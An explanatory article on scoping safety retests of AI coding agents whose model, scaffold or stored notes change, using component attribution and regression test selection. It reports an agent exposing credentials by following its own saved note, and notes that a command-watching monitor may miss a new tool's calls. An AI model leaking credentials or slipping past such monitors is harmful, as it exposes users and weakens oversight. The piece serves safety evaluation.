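# Using component attribution to decide which part of a learning AI deployment to retest

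## The parts of a learning AI deployment and the three ways to scope a retest

An AI agent is software in which a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, works through a task by taking actions, such as running a command, editing a file or searching the web, and reading the results. Developers of the strongest agents test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and choose safeguards based on the results. An agent can become more capable after those tests. It may store lessons from past work and reread them, or its developers may rewrite the code around the model or switch to a newer model. Component attribution, which estimates how much each part of the system contributed to a performance gain, can help people decide which tests to repeat.

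### A coding agent that keeps notes

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and repairing software, is a convenient example because Anthropic documents each file the agent uses to keep notes. Suppose a programmer asks it to repair a failing test.

The base model is the trained model whose weights (the numbers that training sets) the deployment runs on. It reads the request and picks the next step, such as running a test, opening a file or changing a line. The scaffold, which many researchers call the harness, consists of the prompts, tools, skills (stored instructions for particular jobs) and control code that people have built around the model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop it runs. The scaffold sends the model the request with standing instructions and a list of tools, carries out the action the model picks, adds the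 output to the conversation, and sends the whole history back for the next step. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model sees only the part of the agent's state that the scaffold gives it. The model keeps nothing from one step to the next unless the scaffold feeds it back in.

Each new session opens with a fresh context window, the text a model can read at one time. Memory is what the deployment stores from past work and reads again in later sessions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, reports that without it, coding agents lose track of a project's conventions and repeat known mistakes. In Claude Code, the memory is a folder of plain text files that the model writes. If the programmer mentions that some tests need a local database running, the model can save that as a note. It also saves the user's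 preferences, corrections, decisions that the code doesn't reveal, and pointers to information kept elsewhere. The model decides what to save, and some sessions add nothing. An index file lists the notes, and its first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, load at the start of every conversation. The longer notes stay on disk until the model opens them. A note can therefore have no effect for weeks until a task calls for it, which matters when testing what the notes do.

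Claude Code also loads a file of instructions that people write, with build commands and coding standards, which belongs to the scaffold. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, likewise does not count text as memory if the agent never writes or updates it. But an agent can also use an instruction file as memory. The study lists OpenHands, a widely used open-source agent, among those with no persistent memory. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which appeared five months later, describes an OpenHands prompt that instructs the model to write durable facts into the project's instruction file. A release may have added this prompt, or the two studies may have read the code differently. A developer who watches only a folder labelled "memory" could miss facts the agent saves in the instruction file.

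Each part changes at its own pace, the base model least often. Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that scaffolds evolve much faster than developers retrain models. The five open-source coding agents they examined averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, against 0.6 to 0.8 for two conventional programming tools, and updates can install automatically. Memory changes whenever the model writes a note, and products differ in who checks the notes. *Harness Engineering* found that Google's Gemini CLI puts proposed notes in an inbox for the user to review, OpenAI's Codex hands the job to a separate sub-agent in a sandbox, and Claude Code lets the model write directly.

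A configuration is one exact combination of base model, scaffold, memory contents and settings, such as which tools the user allows. An instance is one running copy of a deployment. If two programmers install the same version with the same settings and no notes in memory, they run two instances of one configuration. After a week, the instances have different configurations because their notes differ.

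### What the safety assessment covers

A safety assessment reports findings about one configuration, though readers can easily take them as findings about the model because its name is usually on the cover. The scaffold also contributes to every score. Zhang and colleagues cite public results on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code.

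Memory can also change results when the model and scaffold are frozen. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about agents that get worse as they lose or confuse stored facts, but the reasoning isn't limited to decline. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a safety example. A developer's assistant writes a script that checks whether a service is healthy, and saves a note on the procedure. When the user asks for the health check in a later session, the model follows its own note and exposes credentials, though nobody has attacked the agent. A test on the first day, when the memory was empty, could not have found the problem, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues conclude that the safety of such agents needs testing over time. In their experiments, violations traceable to memory became more frequent as the memory grew.

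The assessment rests on findings from hazard tests, the expensive tests for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. For each test, the developer sets an action line, the score at which it must add safeguards or stop. The safety margin is the distance between the last hazard-test score and the action line. In an invented example, if an agent solved 38% of a set of network-intrusion tasks and the action line is 50%, the margin is 12 points.

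A numerical action line is a simplification that makes the retesting problem easier to state. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, describes its thresholds in words. One way a model can reach "High" capability in cybersecurity is by being able to automate complete operations against reasonably hardened targets, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before deployment. "Critical" capability requires safeguards even during development. Evaluations indicate when a model may have reached a threshold, and people make the determination. The details may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model neared the critical cyber threshold.

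After any change, the developer has to determine which old findings still hold. The release log alone isn't enough for this. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of one deployed agent, found that performance had also changed outside the recorded releases.

### Gains appear on one set of tests and dangers on another

Developers notice gains on a monitoring suite, a set of cheap, general tasks that they can run often. For the coding agent, this might be fifty bug repairs with known answers. Cost may still limit how often they can run a suite. Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced several drops in one agent's quality to particular scaffold changes, all of which had passed the project's automated checks. They suspect that the checks left out full benchmarks because of the cost of running them on every release.

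When performance improves, the developer can look for the source by ablation, which means removing a part, or returning it to an earlier version, and measuring the change in performance. Suppose the agent repaired 60% of the bugs at its assessment and repairs 72% now, after two months in which its notes grew and its scaffold went through several releases. Restoring only the old notes lowers the score to 63%, and restoring only the old scaffold lowers it to 69%. The component attribution is then 9 percentage points for memory (the notes) and 3 for the scaffold.

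These invented numbers add up to 12 points, but real ones often won't. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, compare scaffold components while holding the model and task fixed, and warn that effects can overlap, as when a good plan prevents errors that a later check would have caught. Components can also strengthen one another. An interaction effect is the part of a gain that appears only when two or more changes are present together.

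Even a perfect attribution would show only how much each component contributed to repairing bugs. The findings that may need retesting concern other behavior, such as network intrusion or the exposure of credentials, and results on the two sets of tests need not change together. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, makes this point with the phrase "Capability Evidence Is Not Safety Evidence". A measured improvement is evidence about safety only if the evaluation also measured something relevant to safety.

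Forty of the coding agent's notes might record quirks of the project's build system, raising the repair rate by 9 points but having no effect on an intrusion test. Another might record how to log in to a server that the team uses for trial releases. If that note never affected a bug repair, an ablation on the monitoring suite would assign it zero, yet it could determine the result of a test of whether the agent can move from one machine to another. The health-check note in the example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues is of this sort, and if anything it made the agent better at its job.

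Attribution gives the developer a reason to start with the hazard tests that the notes could influence. The retest is still necessary because attribution cannot supply the new hazard score or show whether the 12-point safety margin still holds.

Some developers and evaluators already use tests that take little effort to run in this limited way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has published a template safety policy in which a model that passes a stated level on such benchmarks must undergo more intensive evaluations of hazardous capabilities. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes automated evaluations that keep pace with frequent releases, alongside expert-led "deep dives". OpenAI's automated evaluations target capabilities, while a monitoring suite of fifty bug repairs is further from the danger, which is a reason to trust the suite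 less. OpenAI plans periodic deeper tests to validate even its own, closer measures.

### Component retest, whole-system retest, retest of other instances

Repeating every hazard test whenever anything changes would be the most cautious rule, but memory alone makes it impracticable. If a thousand programmers use the agent and the model saves one note a day for each of them, the deployment passes through a thousand new configurations daily, and each would need a full set of expensive tests. The results would also be out of date, because the model keeps writing notes during testing. Much of the testing would probably find nothing. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of one scaffold on an unchanged model and found no significant improvement in the share of bugs repaired. This doesn't prove that no hazard score moved, but it suggests that many changes have little effect. Safety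 policies require reassessment after some changes, and according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI includes continuing "light-touch evaluations" between the heavier ones. The developer still has to decide when a change needs more than a light-touch evaluation, and how much more.

A component retest repeats only the hazard tests tied to the changed part and holds the rest of the system fixed. If the ablations attribute most of the gain to memory, the developer might rerun the intrusion tasks that span several sessions, once with the old notes and once with the new, and skip tests that no note could plausibly affect. This takes the least work, and a change in score is easy to interpret because only one thing differs between the runs. But the attribution must be right, and someone must have correctly guessed which hazard tests the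 part can influence. The retest would miss the danger from the login note if nobody thought of notes as a route into other machines. It can also miss a danger that arises only from the new notes and the new scaffold together, particularly if the testers keep the scaffold at its assessed version, because then they never test the combination that users run. Choosing a retest too narrow to reveal that the agent has crossed the action line is called under-testing.

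A whole-system retest repeats the full set of hazard tests on the current configuration. It doesn't depend on the attribution, and it tests the changed parts together. But it requires the full amount of computing and expert time again, and the results take longer to arrive. The agent can keep working during the retest if testers use a read-only copy of its memory, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did, but the result then describes that copy. Even a full set of tests can miss a dangerous note in memory if no task leads the agent to open it, and a higher score doesn't show which part raised it.

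That last gap matters because other instances may be running the changed part. The developer can retest those too, and how many there are depends heavily on which part changed. A new base model or scaffold release reaches every instance that takes the update. Far fewer instances share the same notes. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's memory is local to one machine, with one folder for each code repository, so several working copies of a repository read the same notes, while a colleague's laptop has its own. A setting can point several projects at one folder. Sub-agents, the helpers a session starts for side tasks, mostly do not load the main session's notes.

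The cost of this option grows with the number of instances, and for each one the developer still has to choose between a component retest and a whole-system retest. If the developer credits a gain to one team's notes when a scaffold release produced it, every other team's instance goes untested. If the developer credits the release when the notes produced the gain, money is wasted on retesting instances that never had the notes. Following shared parts can also miss related instances. Two teams doing similar work may correct the model in similar ways, and it may write nearly the same note into separate folders on two machines. A search for shared files would not connect those instances.

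## Record the change and find which earlier test results it puts in doubt

The developer can't start any of the three retests without knowing what changed, and a version number is rarely enough to show that. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained that the agent had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. On March 26, it shipped code meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the code cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so the model kept losing track of why it was doing things. On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the standing instructions that limited the length of the model's messages.

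Each change reached different users on a different schedule, and together they looked like a general, patchy decline. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first. The reasoning bug took more than a week to track down, partly because an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions. These problems were a loss of ability, which users notice and report, but probably nobody would have complained if a dangerous ability had grown the same way.

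### The change record

A useful record has six entries, filled in once for the configuration that the testers assessed and again for the one running now. For the coding agent, two months after its assessment, it might look like this (the values are invented):

| Entry | At the assessment | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Base model version | Model A, March release | Model A, March release |
| Scaffold commit | 4f1a | c97e |
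| Tools and skills | 11 tools, 4 skills | 12 tools (file search is new), 4 skills |
| Memory snapshot | copy of 6 notes | copy of 46 notes |
| Inference settings | reasoning effort medium | reasoning effort medium |
| Date of last assessment | March 5 | March 5 |

A commit is a saved state of the code in a version-control system, and its identifier lets the developer retrieve exactly that code. The memory entry has to be a full copy, because the model overwrites its notes and an ablation needs the old ones. The settings entry should also list any experiments that the company has switched on for some users, since two people on the same release can have different settings.

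The record needs to give the exact model release, because a provider's new version can alter behavior even when the product's own code stays the same. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026), which deals with products such as clinical research platforms, lists "instability under change" among the main risks.

The record should include the reason for each change. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that work together on testing AI, asks evaluators who adjust a test as they go to write down what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. This guidance covers changes to the tests, but the same notes are just as useful for changes to the system under test.

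For each hazard test, the testers should also keep a trace, a step-by-step log of what the agent did. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) record one trace per exchange with the user, with separate entries for operations such as reading memory, calling the model or using a tool. They recorded the traces for debugging and automated checks, but testers can also use them later to check whether an old test used the part that has since changed.

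### Text that the model reads and code that the computer runs

There are two kinds of change to a scaffold or memory, and they leave different evidence. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, a review of agents that revise their own scaffolds, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpreted-state updates" for changes to instructions, stored experience, or the order in which an agent takes existing steps. Executable revisions change the tools, the control code, or how the components connect.

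Whether a change is interpreted or executable depends on the role of the edited part, whatever language it's written in. A few lines of Python that only reorder existing operations count as interpreted, while rewriting one of those operations is an executable change. Adding or deleting notes in memory is interpreted, but editing the function that decides which notes to load is executable. Claude Code's length limit was an interpreted change, and its idle-session bug was an executable one. The reasoning-effort setting doesn't fit neatly into either category, which is a good reason to give settings their own line in the record.

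When executable code changes, engineers can find out which tests ran the changed function, and the change probably didn't affect the results of tests that never ran it. But Wei and colleagues warn that a changed component can cause faults outside the edited module by passing on different outputs or altering data that other components share. Changes to shared context, scheduling or error recovery can also alter what unedited components receive.

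A line in the standing instructions has no such location, because the model receives it at every step of every task. Anthropic tested its limit on message length internally for several weeks and saw no decline. It removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each, and ran a broader set of evaluations, only after the complaints. One of those evaluations showed a 3% drop on two models. Few people would have guessed that a rule about message length would affect code quality. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model after every change to these instructions.

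When stored notes change, a trace can only partly identify which earlier test results are in doubt. It shows which notes the model opened during an old test, but not whether the model would have opened a note that didn't exist yet.

### Regression test selection

Software engineers have worked on a similar problem for decades. After they change a program, they rerun its old tests to check that nothing else has broken, which is called regression testing. Running every test can take too long, so they look for ways to pick only those the change could affect. *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1996) describes what such a method can guarantee.

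In their terms, a test is modification-revealing if the old and new programs give different outputs on it. A selection method is safe if it picks every such test for any program, change and set of tests. No general procedure can identify exactly these tests in advance. Safe methods instead pick a larger group, the tests that run new or changed code or that used to run code since deleted. On any other test, the new program does exactly what the old one did, so the output can't differ. Rothermel and Harrold later turned this idea into an algorithm in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* and proved it safe under certain conditions.

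A safe selection method can still rerun many tests unnecessarily. Suppose a program has 50 old tests, 8 of which would now give a different output, and a method picks 30 tests, including all 8. The other 22 runs are unnecessary.

The proof depends on what Rothermel and Harrold call the Controlled Regression Testing Assumption, which requires testers to hold constant everything that might influence the output, except the code. If someone moves a program to a computer with less memory, it may fail a test that never touches changed code. Random behavior and contact with the outside world can also change test results, and both are common in agents. *Chronicle* (2026), a paper on replaying recorded agent runs, points out that a language model's output isn't exactly reproducible even at temperature zero, the setting at which the model should always choose its most likely next word. Tools also read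 outside data that may have changed since the last run. An old hazard test can therefore give a new result when the developer has changed nothing, so no selection smaller than the full set can be safe in Rothermel and Harrold's sense.

A single changed result also means less for an agent than for an ordinary program. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) point out in *CASPER* that a new version of a system built on a language model can be more accurate overall and still fail cases that the old version got right. They judge groups of related tests together. For hazard tests, this means doubting a finding, such as a score on a set of intrusion tasks, rather than the result of any one task.

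Working out which findings a change affects is harder. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of an agent in commercial use, notes that a change to an agent doesn't directly show which benchmark questions it affects, and instead estimates the full score from past results and a partial run. Another approach is to ask a language model to pick the relevant tests. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, found that coding agents mostly do this when they check their own repairs, and describes the method as unsound because the model can both pick irrelevant tests and miss relevant ones. Irrelevant tests may lead the agent to discard a correct repair, and missing tests may lead it to accept a repair that breaks something.

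### Anand's study of which claims a change falsifies

*Impact Is Not Invalidation* (Anand, 2026) measured how often such judgments are right. A coding agent has stored facts about a code repository, and when the code changes, something has to decide which of those facts are now false. Rechecking every fact after every commit would settle it, but a memory system exists to avoid that work.

Anand used test functions as the stored facts, so that running them would give the right answer without relying on anyone's opinion. A claim was a test that passed ten times out of ten before a commit, and it had flipped if the unchanged test consistently failed afterwards. Looking for tests that failed after a commit produced no flips in 1,005 claims, because projects that test code automatically don't accept commits that break existing tests. Programmers who change behavior on purpose rewrite the test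 in the same commit, so Anand put the old tests back and ran them against the new code. This search covered 23 Python libraries, favored commits that deleted many lines of old tests, and found 184 verified flips in 10,369 claims (1.8%).

Anand tuned the instructions to the models on two of the libraries and tested them on a held-out set of 604 claims from 17 others. Splitting by library matters because claims from one commit share a code change, so a random split would have put near-copies in both sets. The held-out set contains 151 flips, or one claim in four. The proportion is deliberately far higher than in real life, so that each method has enough flips to find.

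| How the method decides that a claim is in doubt | Flips caught | Claims flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test imports a module that the commit touched | 30% | 36% | 21% |
| The definition of something that the test names has changed | 54% | 35% | 39% |
| The test runs a changed line (dependency tracking) | 87% | 52% | 41% |
| A model judges that the commit changed the program's behavior | 69% | 59% | 29% |
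| A model, shown the claim, judges that it no longer holds | 72% | 22% | 79% |

For dependency tracking, Anand used pytest-testmon, a tool that programmers already use to choose which tests to rerun. It first runs all the tests and records which lines of code each one uses. It missed 20 of the 151 flips, all among the fifth of claims for which it had no data and produced no result. But it flagged 52% of the claims, and fewer than half of those had flipped, because most changes to the code a test runs don't affect what the test checks.

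The last two rows of the table differ in the question the model was asked. In one case, a commit had removed a check from the function nth_combination, and the stored claim was about all_equal, a different function in the same library. When asked whether the commit preserved the program's behavior, the model correctly answered no, but using that answer would have meant discarding a claim that was still true. The model correctly answered yes when asked whether the claim still held.

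Most of the second question's improvement comes from asking about the claim, rather than from letting the model see it. When Anand showed the cheapest of five models the claim but still asked about the program's behavior, the share of correct flags rose only from 29% to 30%. Changing the question raised it to 79%. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5, reached 97% on the question about the claim and 31% on the question about behavior. The cheapest model flagged no claims when they were paired with a commit from somewhere else, so it wasn't just reacting to how a claim was worded.

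Flips naturally occur less often than one time in four. Anand calculates that at the natural rate, about 17% of the flags from the claim question would be correct, compared with 4% for dependency tracking. Two libraries supplied 84 of the 151 flips, but leaving out any one library didn't overturn the result. All the libraries were fairly small, and nobody has yet built the method into a working memory system.

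These are code tests, so the result applies to findings about an agent's capabilities only by analogy. Code tests pass or fail, and the cause is in a change that anyone can read. A capability finding is instead a score over many tasks that varies from run to run, and the agent's behavior depends on a model whose workings nobody can read line by line.

Hazard findings also differ from memory systems in which error is worse. A memory system can correct a false fact later but can't recover a true one it wrongly discarded, so Anand cares most about avoiding false alarms. With a hazard finding, a false alarm causes an unnecessary retest, but a miss can leave an agent past the action line without anyone knowing. A method that misses 28% of flips shouldn't clear a hazard finding on its own.

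It seems safer to put a finding in doubt if either the traces or the question points to it. Anand tried a similar combination of the claim question and the check for changed definitions. It caught 81% of flips and flagged about 45% of the claims, which is not clearly better than dependency tracking alone. In an early pilot the two methods had seemed to catch different flips, but this difference disappeared in a larger sample. The main reason to use both in a safety assessment is therefore that traces show only what happened in an old test, and somebody still has to think about what the agent could do now.

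A finding is also easier to check against a code change when the developer states it with exact values. When Anand had the claims rewritten as ordinary sentences, which lose some of those values, the share of flags that were correct fell from 79% to 71%, and the share of flips caught fell from 72% to 67%. For example, "The agent solved 38% of these intrusion tasks with these tools" is much easier to check than "The agent poses limited cyber risk", which is almost impossible to check.

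### A new file-search tool and six earlier findings

Suppose the coding agent's latest release adds the file-search tool in the record above, which searches the contents of every file the agent can read and returns the best matches. Before, the model had to list folders and open files one at a time. The tool is an executable change, but the release also adds a description of it to the instructions the model reads. For each of six invented findings from the assessment, the developer asks whether the tool could make that finding false.

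1. The agent solved 38% of the network-intrusion tasks. This is in doubt. After breaking into a machine, an intruder often looks for saved passwords, and the tool could find in one step what used to take twenty.
2. The agent found 4 of 30 security flaws that testers had planted in a large codebase. This is in doubt, since much of the work was finding the right file.
3. The agent exposed a password in 1 of 100 routine maintenance jobs. This is in doubt as well. A broad search may return lines from a password file that the job never required.
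4. Given a single file containing a known flaw, the agent wrote a working attack for 3 of 40 flaws. This probably stands, because there was nothing to search for.
5. With its tools switched off, the agent refused 198 of 200 requests to write malicious software. This stands, because neither the tool nor its description was present.
6. A separate program that watches the agent's commands flagged 46 of 50 recorded attempts to copy customer data. This is in doubt. The program learned to read typed commands, and a call to the search tool arrives in a different format.

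Four of the six findings are in doubt. A developer who looked only for old tests in which the agent had opened files would have got a different list. It would have included the attack-writing finding, where the agent opened one file, and left out the monitoring program, which the testers had run on recordings with no live agent.

The attack-writing finding is the less certain of the two that stand. The tool's description was in the instructions for any test with tools switched on, and Claude Code's length limit showed that a line of text can have effects nobody predicted. If the test machine held other files, the model might also use the search to find sample attacks. The developer should write down why they kept the finding so that a colleague can dispute the reasoning.

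### A new base model

A new base model puts every earlier test result in doubt. Every test of the agent calls the model at every step, so every test runs changed "code", and Rothermel and Harrold's safe selection includes all the tests. Their example of moving a program to another computer is also a fair comparison, because the same instructions and tools may work differently on the new model.

Asking about each finding doesn't help much either. Anand's models could read the code change, but new weights are a long list of numbers, none labelled with the ability it affects. Wei and colleagues give this as a reason to improve agents through the scaffold. People can inspect and compare instructions, notes and code directly, but they may need further controlled experiments to explain why two versions of a model behave differently.

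The version number isn't a reliable guide to the size of the change. When Anthropic investigated the lost-reasoning bug, it gave its automated code reviewer the faulty code and the other code needed to understand it. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. If an earlier test had found that the agent couldn't spot flaws of this kind, an upgrade of one version number would have made that finding false.

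Rerunning the old tests with the old prompts would not settle every finding either. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that a model's poor results with one prompt are weak evidence of what it could do with a better prompt. Anthropic tunes Claude Code before each model release for the same reason.

All six findings are therefore in doubt, including the two that the file-search tool did not affect. The refusal test used no tools, but it used the old model, and the new one may refuse more or less often. The monitoring program's result of 46 out of 50 is also in doubt, even though that test involved no live agent, because the recordings show how the old model copied data and the new one may do so differently.

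## Work out how much of a gain belongs to memory, scaffold and base model

The change record lists what differs from the assessed configuration, but not how much each difference matters. To measure that, the developer has to run the monitoring suite on versions of the agent that mix old parts with new ones.

Suppose the coding agent now has a new base model (M), a new scaffold (S) and a larger memory (L). The developer uses a harder monitoring suite, and the assessed configuration solves only 20% of it. Each change can be present or absent, which makes eight configurations. These scores are invented.

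| Changes present | none | M | S | L | M, S | M, L | S, L | M, S, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved (%) | 20 | 24 | 26 | 30 | 31 | 36 | 50 | 58 |

All three changes together raise the score by 38 points. Applied to this table, the four common methods of dividing up such a gain attribute between 6 and 22 points to the new scaffold. In the formulas below, v(S, L) is the score with the new scaffold and new memory but the old base model, and v(none) is the score of the assessed configuration.

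### Adding one change, or removing one

The simplest experiment starts from the assessed configuration and brings in a single change:

gain from X = v(X) − v(none)

This gives 24 − 20 = 4 points for the model, 6 for the scaffold and 10 for memory. These add up to 20, which leaves 18 of the 38 points unattributed.

The opposite experiment starts from the configuration that users have now and returns one part to its old version:

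gain from X = v(M, S, L) − v(all changes except X)

Now the model gets 58 − 50 = 8 points, the scaffold 58 − 36 = 22 and memory 58 − 31 = 27. The total is 57, 19 more than the agent gained. In the table, restoring both the old scaffold and the old memory lowers the score by 34 points, from 58 to 24. A developer who added the scaffold's 22 to memory's 27 would expect a loss of 49.

Both experiments measure real effects, but their results differ because the new scaffold and the new notes depend on each other. Perhaps the old scaffold loaded only a few notes into the model's context, while the new one searches them all. Forty good notes would then help little on the old scaffold, and better search would help little with only six notes. The joint benefit requires both changes, so adding only one doesn't produce it and removing either one loses it.

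It's easy to confuse what a part adds when it's introduced with what would be lost by removing it. In *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, Jung and Son (2026) define a part's contribution by removal, but their main result comes from adding parts. They built a program that plays a version of the board game Battleship, adding one layer at a time. A program that only tracked where the ships were likely to be won 50.0% of 54 games. Adding a planning layer raised this to 74.1%, and they credit planning with the largest contribution. But the program with all four layers won only 53.7%. The 24-point gain is what planning added at an early stage. Measuring its contribution to the finished program would require running that program without planning. Luck also affects results over 54 games. The paper describes the 95% intervals around the first two win rates as separate, but they overlap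 slightly (37.1% to 62.9% and 61.1% to 83.9%).

Jung and Son also explain why some parts have no separate contribution to measure. If one prompt makes the model plan, reflect and revise in a single step, you can't delete the planning without changing the text that drives the reflection and revision. The coding agent has a milder version of this problem, because its notes belong to memory but the instruction to write them belongs to the scaffold. Some of the new notes may explain how to use the file-search tool, which the old scaffold doesn't have. When the developer runs the new notes on the old scaffold, the model may waste steps looking for that tool, which would make the notes seem less useful than they are.

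### Running all eight combinations

A full factorial design tests every combination of changes, so the developer can measure the effect of each change with every combination of the others. Memory adds 10 points on its own, 12 with the new model, 24 with the new scaffold and 27 with both, for an average of 18.25. The scaffold adds an average of 13.75 points and the model 5.75.

The four numbers behind memory's average are more useful than the average itself. The notes are worth 10 to 12 points on the old scaffold and 24 to 27 on the new one, and the choice of model hardly matters. The formula for the interaction effect captures this:

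interaction of S and L = v(S, L) − v(S) − v(L) + v(none) = 50 − 26 − 30 + 20 = 14

The scaffold alone adds 6 points and memory alone adds 10, so without an interaction the two together would score 36. They score 50, so the interaction between them adds 14 points. The other interactions are small: 1 point for the model and scaffold, 2 for the model and memory, and 1 for all three together. These interactions and the separate gains from the model (4), scaffold (6) and memory (10) account for all 38 points.

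With three changes, the full design needs no more runs than the add-one and remove-one experiments combined, because those two experiments already cover all eight configurations. But each extra part doubles the number of configurations. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) ran all 32 combinations of five agent components, and ten components would need 1,024. A developer who keeps to three broad parts can usually run the full design on a monitoring suite. With fifty tasks and three repeats, the eight configurations take 1,200 runs. Hazard tests are usually too expensive to run on all eight configurations.

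### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide what a group earns together. If the three changes are added one at a time and each is credited with the rise in the score when it arrives, the credit depends on the order. If the scaffold shipped first, the notes built up next and the new model came last, the scaffold gets 6 points, memory 24 and the model 8. If the notes built up before the scaffold shipped, memory gets 10 and the scaffold 20. A developer who assigns credit by release date is using one of these orders, which may have been accidental.

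The Shapley value is the average over every possible order. Three changes have six orders. Memory comes first in two of them, second in two (once after the model and once after the scaffold) and last in two:

Shapley value of L = (10 + 10 + 12 + 24 + 27 + 27) / 6 = 18.3

The same calculation gives 13.8 for the scaffold and 5.8 for the model. Together with the value for memory, these add up to the true gain of 38, as Shapley values always do. All three are close to the factorial averages, which use the same comparisons with slightly different weights.

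*Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025), a paper about explaining machine-learning predictions, describes how this average divides an interaction. Each combination of parts has a "dividend", the extra score it produces beyond what the smaller combinations inside it already explain. The dividend of the scaffold and memory is the 14 points above. Shapley values split each dividend equally among the parts in the combination, and no other way of splitting always gives the same values.

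| Change | Alone | Share of M–S (1) | Share of M–L (2) | Share of S–L (14) | Share of all three (1) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | – | 0.3 | 5.8 |
| S | 6 | 0.5 | – | 7 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| L | 10 | – | 1 | 7 | 0.3 | 18.3 |

Shapley values split the 14 points equally between the scaffold and memory, so they don't show that the points came from combining the two. An agent whose parts don't affect each other, where the model always adds 5.8 points, the scaffold 13.8 and memory 18.3, would have the same Shapley values. But its notes would raise the score with the old scaffold from 20 to 38.3, while the coding agent's notes raise it only to 30.

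Some loss of this kind is unavoidable when eight scores are reduced to three. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider the choice of sharing rule less important than the choice of what to measure, because no rule can make up for a badly chosen score. *More Is Not Always Better* reports that a reflection step, in which the agent reviews its own work, had a Shapley value of +0.004 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, and +0.065 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Memory's value was close to zero on both, slightly negative on HotpotQA and slightly positive on GSM8K. A developer who changed the monitoring suite could therefore get a different attribution from the same agent.

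### The retest that each reading points to

| Reading | M | S | L | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Removing one | 8 | 22 | 27 | 57 |
| Factorial averages | 5.75 | 13.75 | 18.25 | 37.75 |
| Shapley values | 5.83 | 13.83 | 18.33 | 38 |

The new base model ranks last in all four readings. It still needs testing, because a new model puts every earlier finding in doubt, however little it helps with bug repairs. The readings matter more for the scaffold and memory, and they would be enough to decide what to retest if the base model had stayed the same.

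A developer is most likely to under-test by adding only one change at a time, seeing no large effects, and deciding to retest nothing or only memory. If they retested memory with the old scaffold in place, as in the ablation, the hazard tests would run on a configuration that scores 30 on the monitoring suite, while users have one that scores 58.

Removing one change at a time requires two component retests, one for memory and one for the scaffold. Each compares the current configuration with a version that has one old part, so the developer needs to test the current configuration only once. Both measured effects include the joint effect of the scaffold and notes, so adding them together would count it twice and give a total gain that never happened.

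Shapley values rank memory first and the scaffold second, with 48% of the gain attributed to memory, 36% to the scaffold and 15% to the model. A developer who divided the testing effort by these percentages could still make the mistake of testing the new notes on the old scaffold. The interaction term from the factorial design shows that 14 points appear only in configurations with both changes. This supports a retest that keeps the new scaffold and the new notes together, and includes hazard tests whose results neither change would affect alone. Computing exact Shapley values already requires all eight scores, so the interactions can be reported without further runs.

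### Splitting the variance between scores

Some researchers compare many models and scaffolds at once, with no old version to go back to, and ask how much of the variation in scores comes from each. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five openly available base models inside each of five scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex. The 107 tasks came from medical work, such as computing risk scores, finding one fact in a long patient history, screening patients for clinical trials and resolving insurance denials through web portals. Each model-scaffold pair ran every task three times with different random seeds, for a total of 8,025 runs. The models used the same servers and time limit throughout, so only the scaffold changed within a comparison.

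They write each score, averaged over one kind of task, as a sum of five terms:

score = overall mean + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run deviation

The model effect is the model's average score across all scaffolds and seeds, minus the overall mean. The scaffold effect is calculated the same way, averaging across models and seeds. The interaction is a model-scaffold pair's average minus the overall mean and both effects, so it is large when a scaffold suits some models better than others. The run-to-run deviation is a run's score minus its pair's average. Each source's share of the variance is the sum of its squared terms over all runs, divided by the total sum of squares.

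| Kind of task | Base model | Scaffold | Interaction | Run-to-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Long patient histories | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Data workflows | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
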